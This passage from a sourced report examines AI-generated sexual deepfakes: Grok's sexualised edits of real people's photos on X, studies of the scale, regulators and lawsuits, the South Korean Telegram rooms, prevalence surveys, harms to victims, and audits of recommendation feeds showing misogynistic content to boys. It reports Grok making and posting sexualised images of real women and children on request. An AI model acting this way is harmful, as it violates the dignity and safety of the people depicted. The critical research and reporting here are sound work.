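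Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60% of the confirmed cases, a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit in 54%, and for clothes to come off or more skin to show in 42%, with some overlap between these categories. Others asked for a transparent dress or a different pose. Only 5% asked for swimwear, which fits X's January block on bikinis, though the researchers have no earlier data for comparison. Many of the requested edits sound innocent without the photograph, so a filter that looks only for explicit words will miss them.

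The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but just nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total. X had by then restricted image requests to paying subscribers, so it presumably had payment details for most of the 839. Suspending the nine accounts would have been an easy first step, though it would not have solved the problem.

### Whom they targeted

Fontana and colleagues found that 86% of the conversations targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 80.9% appeared to be women and 19.1% men. In a check, the software labelled apparent gender correctly 99.5% of the time, so the gender split is reliable.

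The results on fame are much less reliable. The software labelled 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, with the rest divided among adult performers, politicians and others. But it assigned the right role in only 52% of the cases that the researchers checked, and the human checkers often disagreed with each other. Fontana and colleagues call their figure for private individuals conservative, since some people in other categories may be private too. But the figure could also be too high, because the software may have labelled some small-time content creators as private individuals. The results support the conclusion that users targeted both famous and unknown people, but not that a quarter of the victims were unknown.

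Among the people the software could identify, an American singer and an American actress each appeared in 28 conversations, and Donald Trump appeared in 20. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

### Why 65% and 3% can both be right

The studies measured different things at different times, so the gap between their numbers does not show that one team made a mistake or that X cut the abuse by a factor of twenty.

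| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About 11 days from 29 December | 1–7 January, scaled to 31 December–8 January | 19 February–27 March |
| Sample | 20,000 images | 525,000 images | 50,041 conversations with an image |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or in apparent sexual fluid | Women in images that software judged sexual | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, with an image that complied |
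| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The Center's definition includes images of invented women in swimsuits, which the Delft definition excludes. That difference alone would produce a large gap even if both teams had studied the same day. They also studied very different periods. In early January, X's owner had just joined in a craze, the feature was free, and Grok's account would produce bikini pictures on request. By late February, the craze had passed, users had to pay, and X had blocked at least the most obvious requests. The teams also counted different units, since one conversation may contain several images, but this probably matters less.

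Nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from the stricter definition and how much from a real fall in abuse. Finding out would require applying the Delft rules to the January images. The 3% also can't be converted into a total, because the researchers don't know what share of Grok's conversations they captured.

X had announced in January that the Grok account would stop making revealing images of real people, so it is fairer to compare the 3% rate with that promise than with the much higher 65%. Confirmed cases continued throughout the five weeks of the study, and on one day they exceeded 6% of the conversations with images.

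### How the company responded

In early January X put the responsibility on its users, warning from its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, is suing xAI. Her side told Fortune (2026) that during this period Musk mocked people who raised concerns and made light of the problem for almost two weeks.

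On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero". The Center's estimate does not strictly contradict this, since a child can be sexualised without being naked. However, CyberScoop reports that researchers found fully nude images of children. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity alongside the new limits.

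Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that the failure began much earlier. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of X's three reports so far mentions Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the surge was a foreseeable result of how the company staffed and planned the product, and the conduct of individual users explains little of it.

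### The investigations

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography services and services where users can encounter one another's content. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that makes an illegal image for one person in private. Ofcom can therefore pursue X over images that appeared on the network, but it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing the same images.

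In October Ofcom narrowed the case after X fixed a fault Ofcom had found, unrelated to the Grok reports, that sometimes let unverified accounts reach pornography. Ofcom is still investigating illegal content on X, including intimate image abuse, and how X handles reports and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, and Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

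The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of global annual revenue. Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided on 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Eleven months after the surge, neither regulator had announced a decision on X's conduct over Grok.

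### The lawsuits

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January, alleging that Grok altered photos of her, including some from her childhood, and that the company failed to remove the results when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI sued her in Texas in return, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer of what appears to be her case to Texas while an appeals court considered her petition, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026).

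A proposed class action in California has gone better for the plaintiffs so far. The lead plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and the next day found an altered version showing her in a bikini (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). Another plaintiff is a man who had posted a shirtless photo. A fourth person in the case, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child.

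xAI tried to move this case to Texas too. KQED reports its argument that the three X users had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts, which the terms treat as consent. The company was relying on the thinnest kind of consent to decide where people could sue over images for which they say nobody had asked them at all. The judge refused to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He also let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

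A separate class action covers people whose childhood photos Grok allegedly turned into sexual images. The plaintiffs have since added Stability AI, another maker of image generators, as a defendant, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), published by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training. No court has ruled on that allegation. xAI is also challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification in court.

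Al-Khatahtbeh's suit, filed on 18 November, most directly concerns who is responsible for the images. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers argue that this content came from the company, because a prompt is "a request for material; it is not the material itself", and Grok's account both made and posted the pictures. The argument seems factually strong, since no user uploaded the fake. The defence can answer that the pictures would not have appeared without a user's instruction. The complaint's allegations remain unproven.

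Some of the images removed her hijab, which the complaint describes as both part of the sexualisation and an attack on her religious identity. An image that only removed her hijab would probably not count as sexualised under the Center's definition. She also alleges that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

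## Fake nudes of classmates, colleagues and women in public life

When Grok altered a woman's photo, she could often see the result under her own post. In South Korea, fakes of schoolgirls, students and teachers circulated in closed chat groups, often among people who knew the victims, and a girl might find out only if somebody told her.

### The Telegram rooms in South Korea

In May 2024, news broke of Telegram groups in which people from the same school or other institution collected photographs and personal details of their peers and used them to make sexual images, according to Cha, Jang and colleagues (2026) in *My Body is Not Your Porn*. They report victims at more than 500 schools. UN Women's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Address Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* reports a lower figure of more than 200 schools, including some primary schools, as well as 70 universities.

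In "humiliation rooms", small groups traded a woman's name, address and family details along with her pictures, so any member could find her. Members circulated lists of possible victims and voted on them. Telegram bots produced many of the images. They offered free trials, then sold credits and rewarded users who recruited others. Police found one group with 1,200 members who shared addresses and student IDs as well as fakes, according to Fortune (2024).

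South Korea had seen similar scandals before. Men had traded hidden-camera footage on a site called Soranet, and Telegram users in chat groups known as the "Nth rooms", which came to light in 2019, had blackmailed women into producing sexual material. Cha and colleagues argue that such abuse has become harder for victims to notice as the technology has changed. Making a fake requires only a woman's profile picture, so the perpetrator no longer has to put a camera near her.

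South Korean police recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of 2024, against 180 in all of 2023, according to Michigan Public (2024). By 14 October the total had reached 921. The Phnom Penh Post reports that 476 of those cases came in after late August, when the story was national news and a police crackdown began, so much of the autumn jump may reflect victims coming forward. But the number of fakes was probably already rising. Between January and July, the government's media watchdog received nearly 6,500 requests to act against sexual deepfake videos, four times as many as a year earlier, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024).

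Of the 474 suspects police had caught by mid-October, 381 were teenagers, including 71 who were too young for criminal liability. Another 75 were in their twenties. Teenagers also made up 59.8% of the 527 victims in police records from 2021 to 2023, according to Daum's *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise*. The suspect figures cover only people police could identify. A boy who makes fake nudes of his classmates for a group of friends is probably easier to trace than the anonymous operator of a bot, so teenagers may make up a smaller share of all offenders than of those caught.

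Asia News Network's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* reports that police later counted 1,827 offences and 1,438 arrests. These totals can't be compared with the earlier ones because by then possessing or viewing such images was also a crime. In police data cited by UN Women, only 59 of 1,423 reported cases led to a conviction, probably in part because many cases were recent and some suspects were children. Telegram was also unhelpful, ignoring requests for account information in earlier cases, the police's head of investigations said, according to DW.

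### How common it is

Police figures miss victims who never report the abuse, so estimates of how common it is depend on surveys. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) provides the early baseline. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries, using quotas for age, gender and region. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of "deepfake pornography", and 1.8% admitted doing something similar to someone else.

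The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 2.2% as the share of people who had had such an image made of them, which seems to be a misreading. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, put the share for creation alone at 1.2%, so the rest of the 2.2% presumably reported other experiences, such as sharing or threats.

The 2025 paper also reports a much higher figure, 8.0%, from a question in the same survey that asked whether anyone had, since the respondent turned 18, created an image in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them naked or in a sexual way. The same people answered both questions in the same month, so the wording must explain the gap. This question is broader because it covers crude edits in ordinary photo software and doesn't require respondents to know what a deepfake is.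 The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for AI-made images in 2023, but it may be well below today's rate, since the survey took place two and a half years before the surge on X. Neither figure includes people who don't know that a fake of them exists.

*Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Eight per cent said they had made AI-generated sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). The definition included pictures of cartoon characters, of people in revealing clothes and of the teenagers themselves, so the figure does not measure how many had made a fake nude of a classmate.

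The survey had no direct question about being a victim, but 11% of those who had seen AI sexual content said some of it showed them, or about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed. Some had made the pictures themselves, so the share of victims by this measure is lower. Common Sense Media also cites a 2025 study by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, in which 6% of young people said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes and 13% said they knew someone who had.

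One survey's results differ greatly from these. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. More than half (55.3%) said they had used a nudify tool to make an image of themselves, and 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent.

There are good reasons to doubt these results. The participants came from a commercial panel that rewards people for taking part. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, and they had been able to read the questions first. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to start, the checks excluded 264 for giving an age outside the target range, even though their parents had put them forward as suitable. A parent's presence would probably lead at least some teenagers to deny making nudes of themselves, yet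 the fifth of participants who answered with a parent present did not differ significantly from the others in their answers. Careless or random answering would produce this pattern, and it inflates the apparent rate of anything rare. Steel's attention and speed checks may not have caught enough of it.

| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Victims | Makers or perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
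| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | "Deepfake pornography" | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | The same adults | Any digitally altered nude or sexual image | 8.0% | No figure |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teenagers, autumn 2025 | AI sexual content of anyone, real or fictional | About 5% had seen content showing themselves | 8% |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers, January 2025 | Naked images made with AI | 36.3% | 55.3%, of themselves |

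It is therefore reasonable to estimate that a few per cent of teenagers in the United States have been victims, which would mean that most large schools have some. This fits a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, cited by Common Sense Media, in which 12% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A single incident can have many victims and be known to hundreds of pupils. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app on photos of more than 30 girls.

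### Where the 96% and 98% come from

Reports often say that 96% or 98% of all deepfakes are pornographic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the 96% to "one study". The figure goes back to a 2019 count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake-detection software. UN Women takes the 98% from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a commercial website. UN News' *When justice fails* repeats it and credits only "a 2023 report". The figures also change as they are repeated. UN Women says women are 98% of the targets, while UN News says 99%.

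Each percentage is the share of pornography among the deepfake videos that a company found online. It depends on where the company looks, and sites devoted to sexual deepfakes are the easiest place to find large numbers of videos. The count misses private chats, such as those in Korea, and leaves out still pictures, which are most of what nudify apps produce. It also doesn't measure how many women are victims. People now use AI to make all kinds of ordinary videos, so the percentage may well have fallen since 2023 even if the number of sexual fakes has risen. The claim that deepfake videos increased by 550% between 2019 and 2023 has a similar weakness, because a wider search in 2023 would also have raised the count.

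The finding that the people in such videos are overwhelmingly women has better support, since the academic study of MrDeepFakes and Fontana and colleagues' work on X both suggest it.

Surveys appear to contradict this. When Umbach and colleagues asked about digitally altered images, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women reported being victims. Both findings can be true, because a website count covers what strangers publish and watch, while a survey also includes cases such as a crude picture that a man's friends made as a joke. Blackmailers seeking money may also have targeted some of the male victims. South Korea was an exception for image abuse of all kinds, real or fake, with 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reporting it.

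Website counts also tend to miss private individuals. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because a famous actress appears in thousands of files that anyone can find, whereas a classmate may appear in one that a few people pass around.

### Who makes the fakes, and why

Researchers have studied people who make deepfake nudes much less than they have studied victims, and few makers have told them why they do it. In Thorn's work, the small group of young people who admitted making deepfake nudes of others mainly described how easy the tools were to get. A 17-year-old boy told Common Sense Media much the same: "you can just do it right there." Easy access explains how someone can act on a passing impulse to make these images, but not why they have the impulse.

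Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 23% agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", but 82% thought that making it without the person's permission should be illegal. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain much of the behaviour.

The Korean rooms suggest that the group itself is part of the attraction. Voting on the next victim makes little sense for someone who only wants a private picture. Cha and colleagues argue that an ordinary picture of a woman becomes "obscene" through what the men in such groups do with it together. They are interpreting news reports, court documents and earlier research, and the members may have seen it differently.

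Other makers want power over a particular person. Asia News Network describes four offenders who pressured their victims into making 79 real explicit recordings in ten months. A former partner may want revenge. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), one participant recalls how she and a boyfriend used an app to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging. She had agreed to this use of her likeness, but after they split up and she married, he sent the videos to her husband without her consent. She was terrified that it would end in divorce.

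Most image abuse of any kind comes from someone the victim knows. In the ten-country survey, almost half of the victims said a current or former partner was responsible for their most significant experience. Partners may be responsible for a smaller share of fakes, since a classmate or colleague can make one without having been close to the victim. Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had made AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, whom the content showed. Of these teenagers, 36% named friends, peers or other people they knew, and 27% named current or former partners. According to the report's summary, over half said the content "targeted people they know", but that figure, 63%, also includes those who said it showed only themselves.

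### What it does to the people depicted

The most detailed accounts of harm concern image abuse in general. McGlynn and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 victims in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Many said the abuse split their lives into before and after. It felt continuous because a picture could resurface at any time and anyone they met might have seen it. They also became isolated and restricted what they did, online and elsewhere. Interviews like these can't show how often such harm occurs, because people who shrugged the experience off are less likely to volunteer.

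Research on fakes is more limited, but its findings are similar. Steel reviews earlier studies in which victims feared meeting people who might have seen the images, avoided social media, and felt powerless and dehumanised. Victims can suffer any of these effects even if viewers don't believe the picture is real.

The ten-country survey reached people whom interviewers may miss. Among victims of any kind of image abuse, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and a third reported damage to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report such damage and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways. Men more often found the experience funny or flattering. One Australian man said that he and his friends were "all army boys who were having a laugh". A Dutch woman said she didn't think it was a problem because the man who had footage of her had kept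 it to himself. Others might feel differently in her position, but her answer shows that not all victims describe the wrong as philosophers do.

All of this is self-reported. Studies that ask victims and other people the same psychological questions provide better evidence, and Umbach and colleagues summarise two. In one, female victims had worse psychological wellbeing than other women, but men showed no such difference. In the other, women whose images had been shared were more than twice as likely to show depression and anxiety. Men showed no such effect, but were over five times as likely to have more general psychological symptoms. These comparisons cannot establish cause, because people who are already struggling may be easier to exploit. The studies also mostly concern real pictures. UN News states that more than half of deepfake victims in the United States have contemplated suicide,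 but it names no study, and the figure should not be repeated until someone identifies the sample.

Schools can make matters worse. Only one boy in the Westfield case received even a temporary suspension, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who had made the images. A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends. Teenagers who may never have been targets are affected too. Common Sense Media, which recounts both cases, found that two-thirds of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about sexual deepfakes of themselves. Of those, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often and 9% had deleted social media accounts.

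### Women in public life

Journalists, politicians and activists can't easily stop posting pictures of themselves, because being visible is part of their work. The largest recent study of them is a survey for UN Women, run from August to November 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, all journalists, human rights defenders, activists, writers or other public communicators.

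Six per cent, or roughly 38 women, said they had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images. The rate was nearly 10% among writers and other communicators and about 5% among journalists. Around one in four had experienced some form of "AI-assisted" abuse, a much wider category than sexual fakes.

The survey reached women through professional networks, and they passed it on to others. Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer such a survey, and Posetti and colleagues state that the results are not generalisable. The 6% applies only to these 641 women, so comparing it with the 2.2% from the ten-country survey can't show that public figures face more risk, although they plausibly do.

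The questions about consequences covered online violence of every kind, including threats and hate campaigns. Nearly a quarter of the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression connected to it, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder. Forty-one per cent censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. Among women journalists the figure was 45%, up from 30% in a similar survey in 2020. Posetti and colleagues report that this rise is statistically significant, but the test assumes random samples, which neither survey used. A different mix of respondents could account for some of the rise.

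The same caution applies to offline attacks. UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* reports that 41% of respondents linked offline harm to online abuse. Down To Earth's *Seven in ten women rights defenders and journalists face online abuse* puts the share among women journalists at 42%, more than double the 2020 level, and reports that the attacks included stalking and physical assault. The women drew this connection themselves, and they are often well placed to do so, for instance when an attacker repeats what a post said about them. But a journalist whose reporting angers powerful people may face both kinds of attack for that reason, without one leading to the other. The figures also don't show how often a fake image came before an assault.

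A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police. Only 10% of those said that it had led to charges, which would be about 16 women. Twenty-seven per cent met reluctance or refusal to investigate, and 24% felt that officers blamed them by asking what they had done to provoke the abuse. The same proportion felt that the police had made them responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects. A French activist described a cyberbullying campaign so severe that the minister for women's rights reported it to the prosecutor, as the minister told her. The activist also filed her own documented complaint, which the authorities dismissed without an investigation.

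## Recommendation algorithms and misogynistic content

Unlike the men in the Korean chat rooms and on the 4chan boards, who sought out others who shared their interest, a teenage boy can come across contempt for women without looking for it. A recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts or videos a platform shows each user, can put it in his feed. Much of this material comes from the "manosphere", a loose network of influencers and online communities that hold that society favours women at men's expense. Its best-known figure is Andrew Tate.

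### How a feed learns

TikTok's main feed plays one short video after another, so a user reveals something with every swipe. For each video it might show next, the software predicts how this user will react, and it ranks the videos by the result. The New York Times described an internal TikTok document in 2021 that gave a simplified version of the sum:

score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected watching time × value of watching time) + (chance of a play × value of a play)

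The company sets the values. The predictions come from the user's own past behaviour and from that of people who watched similar things.

Suppose a 15-year-old usually watches a gym video for six seconds but watches a man insulting his girlfriend for twenty, because he is shocked. The software may have shown him that video only because other gym fans watched it to the end. It records the twenty seconds but cannot directly distinguish shock from pleasure. It then predicts that he will watch similar videos for longer, so it shows him another, and if he watches that one too, the prediction rises again. An angry comment from him also adds to the score used to rank these videos. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting him to see misogyny, because the score is calculated without any reference to women.

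Recommendation algorithms can also reduce a user's exposure to misogynistic videos if he swipes them away. His behaviour determines only part of his feed. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on automated audits, cites a finding that TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of what it showed, with likes and follows having the largest effect.

Watching something is not the same as agreeing to see more of it. *Inside the manosphere*, by the men's health charity Movember, cites research in which 57% of young men said they didn't understand how platforms decide what to show them.

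### Audits with invented users

Outside researchers rarely have access to what a platform recommends to real people, so they create accounts for fictional users and record what appears in the feed. Two audits from 2024 shaped the public debate. In the first, Regehr and colleagues, at University College London and the University of Kent, interviewed young people and drew up profiles of several types of boy who might be receptive to misogyny. *Normalizing toxicity* describes one type as lonely, with low self-esteem and perhaps a history of being bullied, and another as interested in mental health and neurodiversity. The researchers opened TikTok accounts based on these profiles and watched more than 1,000 videos over a week. After five days, the share of videos they judged misogynistic had risen from 13% to 56%.

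Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024), in *Recommending Toxicity*, used ten blank phones at Dublin City University, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform two accounts searched for gym, sports and gaming videos, two searched for manosphere material such as Tate, and one was a control. The researchers went through 400 recommended videos on each phone in eight rounds of 50. Between rounds they ran a search that fitted the account and liked the top five results. By the last round, they report, 76% of the videos on TikTok and 78% on YouTube Shorts were "toxic". (Their own figures for the individual accounts average slightly less, 71.5% and 74.5%.)

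These percentages need two qualifications. First, the researchers watched most videos for only a few seconds, but they watched and liked every manosphere, anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ video that appeared, even on accounts meant to represent users interested only in sport and games. It is therefore unsurprising that the feeds filled with similar material after several hundred videos. Second, "toxic" also covered right-wing commentary, conspiracy theories and videos about being an "alpha" male. Over the whole experiment, videos that attacked or demeaned women or feminism made up 8.3% of recommendations on TikTok and 23.9% on YouTube Shorts.

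Two of the YouTube accounts received manosphere videos within about two minutes, before the researchers had searched for anything. Tate was the most frequently recommended influencer on both platforms. His own accounts were inactive, but ordinary users kept reposting clips of him, so closing an influencer's account evidently does not stop platforms from recommending videos of him.

In a similar Danish audit in 2026, the Center for Digital Pædagogik and the analysis firm Analyse & Tal created eight TikTok profiles of men aged 16 to 19 who liked fitness, dating, investing or gaming. The profiles searched for and interacted with videos on those subjects, then scrolled automatically for an hour. Content that degraded women or promoted limiting their freedom appeared after three minutes on average and in one case after 21 seconds, according to B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter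 få minutters scrolling* (2026).

The time to the first hostile video doesn't show whether a feed got worse as the profiles scrolled. If a profile spends five seconds on each video, it sees 36 in three minutes, so a constant share of one hostile video in 36 would produce the three-minute average. The 21-second figure has the same limitation.

Plan International UK's *Tackling online harm* describes a test that avoids the main weakness of the Dublin design. For five days, researchers spent up to 20 minutes a day on TikTok accounts modelled on children aged 13 to 16. They engaged only with videos that matched each child's hobbies, and never sought out harmful content or interacted with it. The feeds of the six accounts became "clearly gendered" within the first 20 minutes, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. Boys' accounts received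 misogynistic narratives alongside videos glorifying wealth and strength. But Plan counts a very wide range of content as harmful and gendered, from expensive skincare routines to videos that mock feminism, so the result gives little indication of how much outright misogyny the boys' accounts received.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* gives a clearer example of a feed responding to behaviour, though its subject is body image. The Center's researchers ran TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. When they used the accounts as if the boys were growing more anxious about their bodies, TikTok recommended 19 times as many videos about suicide and self-harm.

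### What the accounts cannot show

A test account can show how a recommendation system responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many real boys behave that way. Unlike test accounts, real users have years of history, friends who send them videos and several interests at once, and they get bored. Platforms also change constantly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found that many were hard to reproduce and that their findings often held only briefly.

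TikTok made the first of these points itself when it told VICE News that a report on videos by incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it) did "not reflect genuine behavior that we see on TikTok". After an earlier report, it had removed some of the videos and banned searches for "incel". When Plan's researchers reported suicide and self-harm videos to TikTok, the company found that the videos broke none of its rules.

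TikTok's objection to test accounts has some merit, but the company holds the records that would show how often real boys see such videos. Researchers without them have to simulate users or ask volunteers for their data.

Two recent studies took the second route, and their results are much less dramatic. The Danish team also obtained a full year of viewing history from 29 young men aged 15 to 22 and found an average of five or six manosphere videos a week in each feed. According to B.T., the researchers warned that this is a minimum, because they could not identify everything relevant, and that the 29 do not represent all young men.

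The larger study, reported in Movember's *The Manosphere Content Classification Framework* (2026), covers 142 men aged 16 to 25 in Australia, Britain and the United States. Researchers drew 2,414 videos at random from the past month of the men's TikTok histories. They put 37.7% in a tier of everyday material such as sport, fitness and gaming. Another 4.89% promoted rigid ideas of male status, for instance by treating women as a reward for discipline. (*We analysed the TikTok history of 142 men*, by Fisher, Miller-Idriss and colleagues, gives 6% for this tier.) Only 0.87%, about 21 videos, fell in the worst tier. That tier includes misogyny and violence against women but also self-harm and the promotion of risky drugs, so the share of openly misogynistic videos was lower.

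Although videos from the worst tier make up a small share of the total, someone who watches 200 videos a day would see one or two of them daily. A few men may also have feeds full of such material despite the low average, but the sample averaged only 17 videos per man, far too few to identify them.

Fisher and colleagues describe a "journey" that starts with a gym tutorial and ends in degrading content, and they illustrate it with three videos that one man saw on the same day. These show that such material appears side by side in a feed, but a random sample from a single month can't establish that one kind of video leads to the next.

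### Does the algorithm or the viewer choose?

Women Against Violence Europe, a network of women's organisations, claims that algorithms spread misogynistic content quickly and create closed spaces where violence against women becomes normal (reported in Trindade Pereira, *How is cyberviolence against women and girls spreading across Europe?*). For this to be true, recommendations must lead people to see more misogynistic content, that content must change what they think, and the change must make some of them violent.

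The test accounts support the first step, since several received unrequested hostile videos, but evidence from real viewers complicates it. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who had already scored high on resentment of women and of racial minorities. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to non-subscribers.

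Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the recommender's influence from users' own choices more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their bots first copied a real person's viewing history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations, while the real person kept choosing freely. On average, the bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the people watched.

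Both studies concern politics on ordinary YouTube, where viewers pick a video from a page. On TikTok the next video starts automatically, so the algorithm probably matters more there, though choice still plays a part. *Out with the new, in with the old*, a study of a boys' school, cites a Movember survey which found that roughly two-thirds of young men in three countries engage with masculinity influencers.

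### Does watching change attitudes?

The evidence is weakest on whether watching manosphere videos makes boys think worse of women. Nobody appears to have randomly varied how much of this content boys see over several weeks and then measured their views of women. *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men*, a review, states that exposure to stereotyped content can strengthen belief in traditional gender roles, but believing that men should be providers is very different from hating women. Surveys of manosphere influencers' followers are also hard to interpret, because men who already resent women are more likely to follow these influencers.

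Plan found that boys often met misogyny disguised as memes, and some of the nearest experimental evidence concerns jokes. In *More Than "Just a Joke"*, Ford and colleagues (2008) exposed men to sexist humour and then gave them a chance to support or cut funding for a women's organisation. Men who were already hostile to women were less generous after sexist jokes than after neutral ones, while other men were not. The jokes seem to have made it easier for hostile men to act on views they already held, so sexist jokes in a group chat could matter a good deal even if they don't change any boy's mind.

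Trials that alter the ranking itself offer another way to test this step, though the main ones concern party politics. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking for three months during the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw fewer uncivil posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily adjusted its normal algorithm during the study to reduce misinformation, which may have made the two feeds differ less than they usually would.

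Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find a change in attitudes, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Without help from the platform, they used a browser extension and a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and to move them up or down volunteers' feeds. After ten days, people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

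A two-point shift is small, but the trial lasted only ten days and isolated the effect of ranking. Researchers could use the same design to study posts that demean women. This would be harder on TikTok, because most people use it through a phone app that a browser extension can't reach.

### From attitudes to violence

Men who hold hostile attitudes to women are more likely to report having been sexually aggressive. Murnen, Wright and Kaluzny (2002) combined 39 studies in *If "Boys Will Be Boys," Then Girls Will Be Victims?* and found that sexual aggression was most strongly linked to measures of hostile and exaggerated masculinity. Most of these studies questioned men only once, so they can't establish whether the attitudes or the aggression came first, and a man who has assaulted someone has a motive to believe that women provoke it.

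Changing behaviour may not require changing attitudes. In a trial of the American programme Coaching Boys into Men, sports coaches talked to high-school athletes about respect and abuse. A year later, Miller and colleagues (2013) found less dating abuse among these athletes than among athletes at comparison schools, but no difference in attitudes to gender equality.

Baker and colleagues assert a "clear link" between the rise of male supremacism online and the growing abuse of women. They cite a British survey in which 15% of women had experienced online violence, and 13% of those said it had progressed offline. The survey shows that some online abusers continue in person, but it has no data on what they had been watching.

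### The dispute over pornography

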